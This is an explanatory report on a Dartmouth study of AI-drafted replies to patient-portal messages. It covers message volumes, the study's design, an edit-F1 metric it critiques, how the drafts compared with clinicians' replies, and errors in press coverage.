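# The Dartmouth study of empathy, overdiagnosis and overtreatment in AI-drafted replies to patients

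## Patient messages, AI drafts and the Dartmouth study

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients can look up test results and medications, request prescription refills, book appointments and write to their clinic. A doctor, nurse or other clinician writes back later, often between appointments or in the evening. In the past few years, hospitals have begun using large language models to speed up these replies. These are AI systems trained on text that can write a reply from instructions and material they are given. The model writes a draft, and a clinician edits it before it goes to the patient.

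In 2026 a team at Dartmouth College and its affiliated hospital system, Dartmouth Health, examined how close such drafts come to what clinicians write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) compared the contents of model-written drafts with those of clinicians' replies to the same messages. News coverage that summer simplified the result to AI that sounds empathetic but diagnoses and treats too much.

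### Why the messages pile up

The portal is usually part of the same software as the electronic health record (EHR), the digital version of a patient's chart. In 2024, 92% of American hospitals offered secure messaging through a portal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*, which summarized a federal data brief.

Patients began sending more messages during the COVID-19 pandemic, when clinics tried to limit in-person visits. *Taming the In-Basket*, a study of an academic internal medicine clinic, cites earlier research in which messages to primary care rose by 157% at the pandemic's peak. Volume has stayed well above its pre-pandemic level since.

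The largest count comes from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, whose researchers analyzed more than 8 billion contacts between patients and clinics in records from Epic, the biggest American vendor of EHR software. The system reported in June 2026 that portal messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, while telephone calls fell by only 6% and office visits returned to between two and three per patient per year. The people who write are also writing more often. HealthExec's *Portal messaging proves ‘an expansion of between-visit care’* reports that the study found a rise from 2.2 to 5.4 messages a year per sender. Messaging has therefore mostly added to the older kinds of contact and replaced very little of them.

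*Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up* (Robeznieks, 2025), a news article from the American Medical Association (AMA), describes a study of more than 280,700 outpatient physicians. Primary care physicians received about 10 messages a week asking for medical advice at the end of 2019 and 16 in March 2020. Between June 2019 and March 2022, the time they spent in the record system outside working hours rose from 10.6 to 11.3 hours a week. That is a modest rise on an already large number, and messages account for only part of it. Christine Sinsky, an AMA vice president who co-wrote the study, also cited research in which the quarter of physicians with the most messages had more than six times the odds of burnout of the quarter with the fewest. Physicians with heavy inboxes probably also face other things that wear them out, so messages may not explain the whole difference.

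In interviews, physicians describe a heavier workload than the averages suggest. All ten physicians in *Physicians’ Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* said their group was struggling with the extra work. Physicians reported spending two to five hours a day on messages, including one to four after work, which several called "pajama time". Their employer did not count messages when measuring how much work a physician does.

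Tim Burdick, a family physician at Dartmouth Health and a co-author of the Dartmouth study, has a similar day. According to New England Public Media's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (August 17, 2026), he arrives at 7 a.m., sees around 15 patients, leaves at about 6 p.m. and then starts on his messages. They can add up to roughly 500 a week and keep physicians like him working until 9:30 p.m.

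Burdick's figure of 500 messages a week is far higher than the 10 or 16 in the national study, but the two almost certainly count different things. The national figure covers only patients' requests for medical advice, and its data stop in early 2022, while a doctor's inbox also receives refill requests, scheduling messages and notes from colleagues. Dartmouth's own records allow a rough check. In *Characterizing Patient Portal Usage and Implications*, a preprint that shares three authors with the drafting study, Rahat, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 370,498 messages from 10,206 patients over five years, or about seven per patient per year. At that rate, a doctor responsible for 1,500 patients would get around 200 a week if every message went to that doctor. Burdick's figure therefore seems to describe a heavy week with every kind of message counted, and it shouldn't be taken as typical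 of American physicians. The evening hours are easier to believe, since the interviews and the national data both support them.

### How a model drafts a reply

The procedure is simple, and much the same wherever clinics use it.

1. A patient writes through the portal, perhaps about a new symptom or a drug that doesn't seem to be working.
2. The software passes the message to a language model, together with a summary of the patient's record and an instruction to write a reply.
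3. The model writes a draft.
4. A clinician reads the draft against the message, deletes what is wrong or unnecessary, adds what is missing and sends the result. If the draft is bad enough, the clinician throws it away and starts over.

An example in Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, illustrates the last step. A 32-year-old woman who takes a drug for acid reflux writes that she is constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggests that the medication might call for some change in her diet. The physician's version drops this and asks whether she could be pregnant. The draft is plausible enough that a tired reader might well have let it through, but the physician wanted more information before offering an explanation, so the edit amounts to writing a different message.

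Seegmiller and colleagues separate two ways in which drafting can fail. If clinicians have to rewrite most of what the model produces, the tool adds to the work it should reduce, which the paper calls unreliability. If clinicians send poor drafts without fixing them, the patient suffers the consequences, which the paper calls irresponsibility. In practice, careful checking protects the patient but uses up the time that the draft should have saved, and the clinicians with the most messages have the least time to check.

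Health systems that use AI drafting emphasize human review. Washington University in St. Louis, whose medical school shares a record system with the hospital group BJC HealthCare, says that clinicians review each draft from Epic's tool and that the tool never sends a message by itself. The two institutions have opened the tool to all their outpatient providers, and their clinicians receive more than 5 million messages a year. Much of this correspondence never needs a doctor, and Epic advertises the feature as one that drafts replies for nurses "to review, edit, and send".

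### How many clinicians use it

Using AI to draft replies to patients is common in 2026, but not the norm. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of physicians reported using AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. The survey went out in January and February, and 1,342 physicians answered that question. Of those who thought this use relevant to their practice, half already did it or expected to within the year.

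Surveys of institutions give higher numbers. The market-research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed executives at 120 American health systems. *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reported that 36% of the systems used AI to draft replies to patients. Use had grown 80% in a year, so the share must have been about 20% in 2025. A gap between 36% of systems and 19% of physicians would be expected if hospitals can switch the tool on for only a few departments, only for nurses, or for doctors who then ignore it. Both surveys rely on self-reports from a sample of respondents.

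Epic would be in the best position to give a total. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) puts the company's share of the market for hospital record systems at 43.7% and reports that more than 85% of its customers use some Epic AI. The 85% figure covers uses from chart summaries to note-taking, so it doesn't show how many customers use AI to draft messages. At an earlier customer meeting, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said that 150 health systems and medical groups were using the drafting tool and that it produced a million drafts a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*.

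*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts they were offered.

### The study and its publicity

Dartmouth Health has been slower to adopt such tools, and its clinicians did not use the study's models to answer patients. Seegmiller and colleagues used six models of different sizes with real past portal messages from a rural health system and a smaller set of partly artificial ones. They wanted to find out what a good reply contains, how to measure automatically how much editing a draft would need, and whether changing the models could reduce that editing.

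Parker Seegmiller, a doctoral student in computer science, led the work with Sarah Preum, the professor who runs the laboratory where he works. Burdick and Sarah Greer, a former Dartmouth Health physician, contributed a clinical perspective. The other authors are Joseph Gatto, Ganza Belise Isingizwe and Rohan Ray. The team posted a preprint in January 2026. In July, Seegmiller and colleagues presented the paper in San Diego at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language and computing, and it appeared in the conference proceedings.

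Given only a short instruction, the models nearly always wrote something empathetic. They also explained symptoms and test results, and proposed treatment, far more often than the clinicians did. They seldom asked the patient a question first, which clinicians did fairly often. Most of the content of a typical draft did not appear in the clinician's reply, but clinicians who answered the same message also differed a great deal from one another. Giving the models more guidance, or training them on clinicians' preferences, closed some of these gaps but not others.

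The paper's title and most of its argument are about editing. The university's press release kept that focus and added a line from Preum: "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one." NEPM then shifted the emphasis with a headline saying that AI can make doctors sound more empathetic "but overdiagnoses and overtreats". Preum's remarks in the interview partly support that emphasis. She described models that go straight to the cause of a pain when a clinician would ask when it started, and that suggest a medication when a clinician would hold back.

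Both accounts also get details of the set-up wrong and make the study sound closer to clinical use than it was. The hospital network did not allow the models to be used on live messages, but Dartmouth describes a portal "that uses AI to draft responses", as if the drafts had come from a working system. NEPM says the researchers trained all six models on the patient conversations. They trained only the three small ones, which they could run on their own secure server, and the three larger ones never received a real patient's message.

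### What overdiagnosis and overtreatment mean

In medicine, "overdiagnosis" means diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the patient. This is narrower than the everyday sense, which might include any diagnosis made too quickly or too often. Suppose a routine blood test on a man of 82 leads to a biopsy that finds a slow-growing prostate cancer. The diagnosis is correct, but if he would have died years later of something else without ever noticing the tumor, it has caused him worry, and perhaps an operation, without any benefit.

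Overdiagnosis differs from misdiagnosis, in which the patient doesn't have the condition at all. Another doctor can often catch a misdiagnosis by looking again. Overdiagnosis can almost never be identified in a single patient, because no one can observe how that patient would have fared without the diagnosis. Researchers have to estimate how common it is from large groups, for instance by comparing people who had a screening test with similar people who did not.

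Overtreatment is treatment whose expected benefit does not outweigh its harm. A familiar example is an antibiotic for a common cold. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't affect viruses, so the patient risks diarrhea or a rash for no benefit. The doctor in this example has diagnosed the cold correctly, so overtreatment can happen without overdiagnosis. But the two often occur together, as they would if the 82-year-old had surgery for his harmless tumor.

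Both definitions depend on how a diagnosis or treatment affects the patient over time, compared with going without it. Comparing a draft with a clinician's reply doesn't measure that effect. A draft can contain more explanation or advice than the clinician chose to write without harming the patient, and a clinician can also recommend too much. Seegmiller and colleagues write in their discussion that the models' tendency to explain and recommend "can lead to overdiagnosis and over-treatment". They don't define either term there, and because no draft reached a patient, the study has no patient outcomes that could be used to count cases of either.

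## The messages, the clinicians' replies and the models tested

Seegmiller and colleagues began with about 610,000 messages sent through Dartmouth Health's portal between January 2020 and September 2024. The messages came from primary care and covered symptoms, medications, treatment plans, appointments and other topics. The researchers kept every message that a patient had initiated and a clinician had answered in writing. That left 146,000 message-reply pairs from 10,105 patients aged 18 to 80.

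Keeping only messages with written answers probably changed the mix of problems in the sample. A nurse who reads about chest pain may well call the patient, and if nobody also wrote back, that message isn't among the pairs. The pairs may therefore contain fewer urgent problems than the inbox did. Of the patients, 64% were women, and Dartmouth reports that people over 55 sent 65% of the messages.

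Each pair comes with a summary of the patient's chart as it stood before the message. It gives the patient's age range and gender, current health problems, up to ten recent visits or diagnoses, and medications. One published example describes a woman in her late thirties with an underactive thyroid, back pain and six entries on her medication list. The summary has no heading for test results, doctors' notes or earlier messages, all of which a clinician could look up before answering.

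That gap matters because patients leave out a lot when they write to their own clinic. In *Follow-up Question Generation For Enhanced Patient-Provider Conversations*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) observed that patients commonly assume the reader knows their medical background. A nurse can answer a patient who asks whether Tuesday's blood test was all right, but a model with only the summary has to guess or avoid the question. Some of the differences between drafts and clinicians' replies must come from this missing information, however good the model's judgment is.

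The researchers set aside 144,000 pairs for training and drew their test messages from the remaining 2,000. Two test sets had 300 real messages each, and a third had 100 partly artificial ones. All the comparisons between drafts and clinicians' replies therefore come from these 700 messages. Press reports tend to give the size of the whole dataset instead. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, for instance, attributed the findings to 146,000 real messages. Still, 700 is a lot for this kind of research. The earlier study that Seegmiller and colleagues consider most similar to theirs tested its model on ten messages.

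### Eight themes

To compare replies by content, the researchers needed a list of the things a reply can contain. They used real replies and also asked clinicians what they would ideally write, since a clinician in a hurry may leave out things they consider good practice.

The researchers individually interviewed two primary care physicians and nine primary care nurses, all regular users of the portal. The interviewers asked the clinicians about their goals when answering patients, showed them sample messages, and asked how a reply would change if some detail of the message changed. The researchers drew up a first list of themes from these interviews.

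Three authors, one of them a primary care physician, then read a random sample of 100 real messages with their chart summaries and replies. They worked in batches of 25 replies. In each batch, they gave every sentence or similar piece of a reply a narrow label, called a frame, such as "explanation of test result", and then grouped the frames into broader themes. After four rounds and advice from two more physicians, they had 67 frames in eight themes.

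| Theme | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Acknowledging a problem, thanking or encouraging the patient | "You've been doing a great job with your tapering." |
| Symptom questions | Asking about symptoms and their history | "Has your pain only been in your lower back?" |
| Medication questions | Asking what the patient takes, and how | "Have you been taking your amoxicillin regularly?" |
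| Medical assessment | Explaining a symptom, a test result or a prescription | "Your iron levels look normal." |
| Medical planning | Proposing tests or treatment, giving medical instructions | "Let's get you in for a bloodwork test." |
| Logistics | Scheduling, billing and clinic rules | "We can only offer telehealth in the state." |
| Care coordination | Arranging who will contact whom, and when | "We'll reach out after we receive the results." |
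| Contingency planning | Advice in case things get worse | "If you're feeling dizzy, please call triage." |

The headlines about diagnosis and treatment are based on two broader themes, medical assessment and medical planning. Telling a patient that her iron is normal counts as assessment, even though it is closer to ruling out a diagnosis than making one, and ordering a blood test counts as planning. A reply can therefore contain both themes without naming a disease or a drug.

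The borders between themes are also a little arbitrary. Seegmiller and colleagues give the example of a question about diarrhea while on amoxicillin, which concerns both a symptom and a medication. They allowed each sentence only one theme to keep the counting simple, and used an "other" category for sentences that fitted none of the eight.

### Three sets of reference replies

The reference replies, the clinician-written texts with which the researchers compared the drafts, came about in quite different ways.

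| | Sent-reply set | Nurse-written set | Synthetic-message set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 300 real | 300 real | 100 partly artificial |
| Who wrote the replies | 196 clinicians | 4 nurses | 1 physician, plus 2 nurses for 40 of the messages |
| Conditions | Ordinary working day | Paid survey | Paid survey |
| Average message | 69 words | 83 words | 110 words |
| Average reply | 55 words | 53 words | 70 words |
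| Replies with symptom questions | 5% | 23% | 79% |

The sent-reply set contains the replies patients received. Clinicians wrote them between other tasks, and some pasted in stock paragraphs, for instance telling patients with certain symptoms to call the COVID-19 hotline. This is probably one reason reply length varies much more in this set than in the other two.

For the nurse-written set, the researchers paid four primary care nurses who work in the portal every day. They showed the nurses the chart summary and the message in an online survey and asked what they would include "if you had unlimited time". Each theme had its own text box and prompt. The contingency planning box, for example, was for a "backup/red flag plan", if applicable. Two more boxes were for anything else and for notes and assumptions. The researchers paid $50 for every ten replies, which they expected to take an hour.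 That works out to about six minutes per reply, which is not unlimited time but is probably more than many messages get on a working day.

A physician with more than 15 years' experience answered the synthetic messages through the same survey. Two nurses also replied to 40 of these messages so that the researchers could see how far clinicians agree with one another.

The survey seems to have shaped the replies. In one synthetic message, a patient complains of weakness that makes everyday activities harder. One clinician's reply opens with sympathy and asks seven questions, the last of them about changes in medication. It then tells the patient to call for an urgent appointment and ends with advice about when to dial 911. The reply follows the order of the survey's boxes, and most clinicians would probably write less methodically when answering messages in the evening.

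The nurses had a box to fill in for every theme, but they left many empty. By the study's automatic count, only 7% of their replies contained contingency planning, compared with 56% in the synthetic-message set. On average, they wrote no more than their busy colleagues.

The gap in symptom questions is harder to explain. Gatto and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2025. Nine clinicians with time to think wrote an average of 9.3 questions per synthetic message, while replies from ordinary working days averaged 3.4, even though the researchers had picked only replies that contained questions. Gatto and colleagues suggested that clinicians ask more when they have more time, and that people behave differently when they know they are being studied.

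Both explanations could apply to the drafting study, but its design can't separate them from others. The sent-reply and nurse-written sets contain different messages, as their average lengths show, so the rise from 5% to 23% may partly reflect what patients wrote about. The survey was the same, so the further rise to 79% must be due to the physician, the artificial messages or both. Most of the examples in the paper describe a symptom that would make almost any clinician want to know more. If the nurses had answered the 300 messages in the sent-reply set, the effect of working conditions would have been much easier to see.

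Seegmiller and colleagues give each of the three sets equal weight when they average across them, so the 100 synthetic messages count as much as 300 real ones. This affects any average for clinicians' replies. For example, the share containing symptom questions is 36% with this weighting, but would be about 23% if every message counted equally.

### How the synthetic messages came about

Real portal messages contain private medical information, so the researchers could neither publish them nor send them to an outside company. They used synthetic messages instead. The method comes from *In-Context Learning for Preserving Patient Privacy* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2024). It was meant to make artificial messages sound like patients wrote them, because language models tend to write too formally by default.

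The team chose ten real messages that varied in length and health problem. A trained member replaced names and other identifying details by hand with invented ones. The researchers then gave a language model all ten messages as examples, along with a short description of a new situation, such as a patient with swelling and stiffness, and asked for a message to match.

To test the result, two people with long experience of portal messages ranked three versions of each of ten messages by how real they seemed, without knowing which method had produced each version. Versions written with the ten examples had an average rank of 1.55, where 1 is best, while those from two models without the examples averaged 2.2 and 2.25. The test was small and compared artificial messages only with one another, so it supports using examples but doesn't show that the messages would pass for real ones.

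For the drafting study, the researchers combined messages of this kind with real charts from which they had removed identifying details, so the set is only partly artificial.

### Which models answered which messages

Privacy also limited which models could be tested on which messages. Dartmouth's *AI Helps Streamline Patient Portal Messages* (2025) says the real messages were kept on secure servers with no network connection. Any model that answered them had to run on those servers, which ruled out the largest models.

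The researchers chose three local models, each with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They were Meta's Llama 3, a version of Llama 3 adapted for healthcare called Aloe, and Alibaba's Qwen3. These three drafted replies to all 700 test messages. The frontier models, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, answered only the 100 synthetic messages.

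The researchers tested each local model in five versions. The unadapted version had only a short instruction, the message and the chart summary. Another also had a description of the eight themes, and a third had five similar past messages with their replies. The researchers trained the last two on the Dartmouth conversations. The frontier models had no such training and came in two versions, one with the short instruction and one with the themes. Together, the models wrote about 11,000 drafts, 600 of which came from the frontier models.

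The short instruction tells the model to respond "as though you were their doctor" and doesn't mention length, the clinic's procedures or asking the patient questions. A hospital could easily write a fuller one, so the unadapted drafts show what these models do by default and may not resemble drafts from a product that a hospital has set up carefully.

It also asks for a doctor's reply, while nurses wrote all 300 replies in one of the test sets. Most nurses are not allowed to diagnose or prescribe on their own authority, but the replies give little evidence that this difference in role is why the drafts offer more explanation and treatment. The physician who answered the synthetic messages gave a medical assessment in 33% of replies, compared with 31% for the nurses, and included medical planning much less often than they did.

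### What the press got wrong

NEPM and Dartmouth's press release both blurred the distinction between the local and the frontier models. NEPM reported that all six models trained on the patient conversations. According to the press release, the team plugged TADPOLE, its method for training a model to prefer replies with the themes clinicians consider good, into "six commercial LLMs". The team used TADPOLE only on the three local models, which anyone can download.

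Both accounts also list ChatGPT among the models. The study used GPT-OSS, which OpenAI likewise offers for download and which is separate from the models behind ChatGPT.

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) makes a more serious mistake. It lists drafts "from the portal system" alongside those from Claude, Gemini and the others, as if Dartmouth Health were already using its own drafting tool. The press release's misleading wording probably caused this mistake. The hospital network allowed no live use, and a year earlier Dartmouth had described drafting as one of several tools still in development.

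JUCM's headline, *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*, is wrong for a similar reason. No clinician in the study rewrote a draft. The replies in the sent-reply set had gone out to patients before the study's models drafted anything, and the paid clinicians in the survey saw only a chart and a message. The physician in Dartmouth's example, who asked a nauseated woman whether she might be pregnant, almost certainly never saw the AI's suggestion about her diet.

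### What the design leaves out

The researchers estimated editing by comparing two finished texts, and real editing could take more or less work than they estimated. A clinician with a decent draft may keep sentences she would never have thought of because they are good enough, and so make fewer changes than the comparison predicts. But the comparison leaves out the time she spends checking the draft.

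The Dartmouth team didn't measure editing time, so the study can't support Shryock's summary that the drafts "often create more editing work than they save". No patient read the drafts, so it also can't show whether patients would have understood or liked them. The team plans to measure editing time next, and to have doctors and patients rate the trained models' replies.

All the real messages come from one rural health system. Gatto and colleagues, who drew on the same system in 2025, saw some advantage in this because medical text collections may underrepresent rural patients. But they also warned that its clinicians may favor questions that suit the patients they usually see. Such local habits would affect the themes, the reference replies and the training data. Clinicians elsewhere might use the portal differently, for example by prescribing through it more readily.

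The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Newer models may well ask more questions or explain less, but the study can't show whether they do. Anyone can easily test a current model on the 100 synthetic messages, which the researchers published with the clinicians' replies. The 600 real messages have to stay on Dartmouth's server, so only the team can repeat the test on those.

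## How much of a draft a clinician would have to change

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated editing from finished texts, using a program they wrote that has a language model compare each draft with the reference reply. The program gives a score from 0 to 1, called edit-F1. The study's most quoted figure, a 25-26% reduction in editing, comes from this score. Whether clinicians would notice such a reduction depends on what they would have done without the draft.

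### Counting matches, additions and deletions

The program goes through the clinician's reply one sentence at a time.

1. It splits the reference reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, a second language model, the judge, receives that sentence and the whole draft. It outputs either the passage of the draft with the same content or the words "NO MATCH".
3. A sentence with a match counts as an expected match (EM), which the clinician wouldn't have to write. A sentence without one counts as an expected addition (EA).
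4. The program removes every matching passage from the draft and counts the sentences that remain. These are the expected deletions (ED).

Suppose the clinician's reply has 5 sentences and the draft has 10, and 2 of them match. Then EM is 2, EA is 3 and ED is 8, which gives three scores:

- Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician can keep: EM / (EM + ED) = 2/10 = 0.2.
- Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains: EM / (EM + EA) = 2/5 = 0.4.
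- Edit-F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean: 2EM / (2EM + EA + ED) = 4/15 = 0.27.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a model can't score well by writing either a huge draft that covers everything or one safe sentence.

The judge compares meaning rather than wording. In one example that the researchers labeled by hand, the clinician asked, "Have you eaten anything out of the ordinary for you?" The draft asked about recent changes in diet or significant stress, and this counted as a match. In another, the clinician invited the patient to report any trouble getting a medication, while the draft only offered help with "questions or concerns", which was too vague to count.

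Counting whole sentences is a crude way to measure how much a clinician would have to change. If a draft sentence gives the wrong dose, the program counts one deletion and one addition, although the clinician would only change a number. An extra sentence of five words counts as much as one of thirty. Two sentences of the reference reply can also match the same passage of the draft, which slightly inflates precision.

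### How well the judge works

Three of the authors prepared 500 examples to train and test the judge. Each example paired a sentence from a clinician's reply to a synthetic message with a draft by Aloe, the local model adapted for healthcare. They copied out the matching part of the draft, or noted that there was none, and took doubtful cases to two clinicians. They trained the judge on 450 examples and tested it on the other 50. The best of ten versions, based on Llama 3, agreed with the human labels 96% of the time.

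That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the test examples had the same answer. The published breakdown implies that about 36 of the 50 contained no match, so a judge that always answered "NO MATCH" would have scored 72%. The chosen judge got all the non-matches right and made its errors on the 14 or so real matches. If it behaves the same way elsewhere, it misses a few matches and scores the drafts slightly too low. But 14 cases is a very small sample, and all of them involved Aloe's drafts. Seegmiller and colleagues report no separate test on drafts by Claude or Gemini, or on the hurried replies in the sent-reply set.

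Two replies can serve the same purpose but share few details, so the researchers added a looser score based on themes. A second judge labels each sentence with one of the eight themes or "other", and the program compares the themes in the draft with those in the reference reply. If the clinician's reply includes a question about fever and the draft includes one about dizziness, they match in theme but not in content.

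One author labeled the sentences for this judge, 175 for training and 50 for testing, with advice from two clinicians. The judge's own F1 score on the test was 0.82. It was best at symptom questions (1.00) and empathy (0.94), and weakest at medical assessment, medication questions and contingency planning (0.67 each). The 50 test sentences covered nine labels, an average of only five or six each, so the scores for single themes are rough. The sentences came from Aloe's drafts, but the judge also labels clinicians' sentences.

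### What the draft saves, and compared with what

Seegmiller and colleagues say that edit-F1 gives the expected reduction in a clinician's editing if additions and deletions count equally. They don't say what the reduction is measured against. The calculation that follows isn't in the paper, but it needs only the three counts.

In the example, the clinician has to delete 8 sentences and add 3 to turn the draft into her own reply, a total of 11 changes. If she deleted all 10 sentences and wrote her own 5, she would make 15. Editing saves 4 of those 15 changes, or 0.27, which is the edit-F1 score. The share saved always equals edit-F1, because deleting everything and rewriting takes (EM + ED) + (EM + EA) changes and editing takes ED + EA, so editing saves 2EM. Dividing 2EM by the number of changes needed to delete and rewrite gives the formula for edit-F1.

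Edit-F1 therefore measures how much work a clinician saves by editing the draft instead of deleting all of it and rewriting it. But nobody needs to delete the draft, because a clinician can ignore it and start from a blank page. In the example, starting from a blank page takes 5 changes, while editing takes 11.

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital, where the record system let them start each reply from the AI draft or from an empty box. The clinicians started from the empty box 42% of the time.

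Writing a reply from a blank page takes EM + EA changes, and editing a draft takes ED + EA. Since EA is the same in both cases, editing is less work only when ED is smaller than EM. The draft must therefore contain more sentences to keep than to delete, which is a precision above 0.5. Recall affects how much work a good draft saves, but not whether it saves any.

Counting a deletion as equal to an addition penalizes the drafts too heavily, since deleting a sentence usually takes less effort than writing one. If a deletion takes *d* times as much effort as an addition, editing a draft takes less effort than starting from a blank page when the draft's precision exceeds *d* / (1 + *d*).

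| Cost of a deletion (addition = 1) | Precision needed to beat a blank page | Cost of editing the example draft (blank page = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 11 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 7 |
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 3.8 |

Editing the example draft takes as much work as writing the reply from scratch if a deletion takes a quarter as much work as an addition. Even if deletions took no work, the clinician would still have to write the 3 missing sentences, so the draft could save her at most 40% of the work of writing from scratch, which equals the draft's recall.

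Nobody has measured *d* for portal messages, but *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how doctors delete text. Nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by correcting drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They made 63 deletions, 29 of which removed two or more sentences at once. Deleting a whole paragraph at once takes much less work than the number of sentences in it suggests.

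However, a clinician has to read every sentence of a draft, whether she keeps it or deletes it. One of the surgeons described the drafts as a "maze of information". In the Dutch hospital, clinicians typically spent 53 seconds reading before they started work on a draft they went on to use, compared with 34 seconds before starting a blank reply. If reading a draft sentence takes *c* times as much effort as writing one, and deleting it takes *d* times as much, the precision needed rises to (*d* + *c*) / (1 + *d*). If *c* and *d* are both 0.1, the threshold doubles from 0.09 to 0.18.

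### How the drafts scored

The table gives the average content scores from Seegmiller and colleagues. The last column uses the calculation above to show how little effort a deletion would have to take, compared with an addition, for editing a draft of that precision to take the same effort as writing from a blank page. This leaves out the time spent reading the draft.

| Draft written by | Messages | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 | Break-even cost of a deletion |
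|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local models, unadapted | Sent-reply set | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Local models, unadapted | Nurse-written set | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Local models, unadapted | Synthetic-message set | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS, short instruction | Synthetic-message set | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS, with themes | Synthetic-message set | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
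| Gemini, short instruction | Synthetic-message set | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Gemini, with themes | Synthetic-message set | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Claude, short instruction | Synthetic-message set | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Claude, with themes | Synthetic-message set | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Another clinician | 40 synthetic messages | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

On real messages, about one sentence in fifteen of an unadapted local model's draft matched anything in the clinician's reply. No row's average precision, the share of draft sentences that match the reply, is close to 0.5, even for the local models trained on Dartmouth's messages. If deleting a sentence takes as much work as adding one, the average draft in every row would take more work to correct than writing the reply from scratch, though individual drafts may do better.

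Much of the problem is the drafts' length. Dividing recall by precision gives roughly the number of sentences in a draft for each sentence of the reference reply. This ratio is about two for Claude and Gemini, four or five for the unadapted local models on real messages, and about seven for GPT-OSS with the short instruction. GPT-OSS covered almost as much of the reference reply as another clinician did, but a reader would have had to find that content in a very long message.

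Claude and Gemini covered more of the reference reply than another clinician did, with recall of around 0.4 against 0.25. A draft twice as long is more likely to include something the clinician also wrote, so the higher recall doesn't show that they understood the patient better. Their lead over the local models is easier to interpret, since both groups answered the same 100 messages. But the local models did better on these messages than on real ones, and Claude and Gemini would probably also do worse on real messages, where the answer often depends on something elsewhere in the patient's record.

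Seegmiller and colleagues write that describing the eight themes improved all three frontier models, which is true of their theme-level scores. At the content level, the description helped Gemini and GPT-OSS, but Claude's score fell from 0.25 to 0.22.

The theme-level scores are much higher throughout. They range from 0.47 to 0.61 for the unadapted local models and average 0.53 for the frontier models with the short instruction, compared with 0.62 for another clinician. So the drafts were much closer to clinicians' replies in the kinds of content they included than in the details.

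### Clinicians disagree with one another

The clinicians' score of 0.24 comes from the 40 synthetic messages that a physician and two nurses all answered. The researchers treated each person's reply as a draft for each of the other two, which gave six pairings per message and 240 comparisons in total. All three saw the same messages and charts and filled in the same survey, yet on average only about a quarter of one person's reply matched another's.

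The published replies to a patient with seasonal allergies show how this can happen. The patient's over-the-counter medicines aren't helping enough, so the patient asks for something stronger or an appointment. One clinician sympathizes and asks which medications the patient has tried and what has helped before. The other asks six questions, tells the patient to call for an appointment, and adds that the triage nurses are available if things get worse. Both replies are sensible, but the first has two sentences and the second has eight, and they share little except the question about what has helped.

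If that question is the only match, edit-F1 is 0.2 whichever reply serves as the draft, but the work involved is very different. A clinician turning the short reply into the long one deletes one sentence and writes seven, which is as many changes as writing all eight from scratch. AI drafts usually resemble the opposite case, in which she turns the long reply into the short one by deleting seven sentences and writing one, when she could have written just two from scratch.

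Some of the disagreement is about what is good for patients. Clinicians told the researchers that they differ on contingency planning because some think a list of warning signs burdens patients more than it helps. The clinicians' theme-level score for contingency planning was only 0.06.

A low F1 score for a single theme doesn't always mean that clinicians disagree, because F1 doesn't count the cases where both leave the theme out. Two clinicians could agree on nearly every message and still score close to zero. Seegmiller and colleagues also cite the clinicians' score of 0.07 for medical planning as a sign of their individuality, but all three clinicians left medical planning out of their replies to 93% of the messages.

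The researchers conclude that models need to adapt to individual clinicians. Disagreement this large between clinicians is also a reason to doubt the test. If a careful reply from an experienced colleague scores 0.24, a low score alone can't show that a draft is bad. The paper doesn't report a test in which the same clinician answers the same message twice, some weeks apart. If the two replies matched closely, adapting to individuals would be promising, but if they also scored around 0.3, much of the difference would be chance, which adapting couldn't remove.

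### Editing a draft and writing a separate reply

Machine translation researchers have faced a similar problem. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) counted the edits needed to turn a computer's translation of an Arabic sentence into one by a human translator. They then had people correct the computer's version directly, changing as little as they could while getting the meaning right, and counted again. The count fell by a third, from 49.6 to 33.5 edits per 100 words. The first count was too high even though it used the closest of four human translations, whereas the Dartmouth comparison uses only one reference reply.

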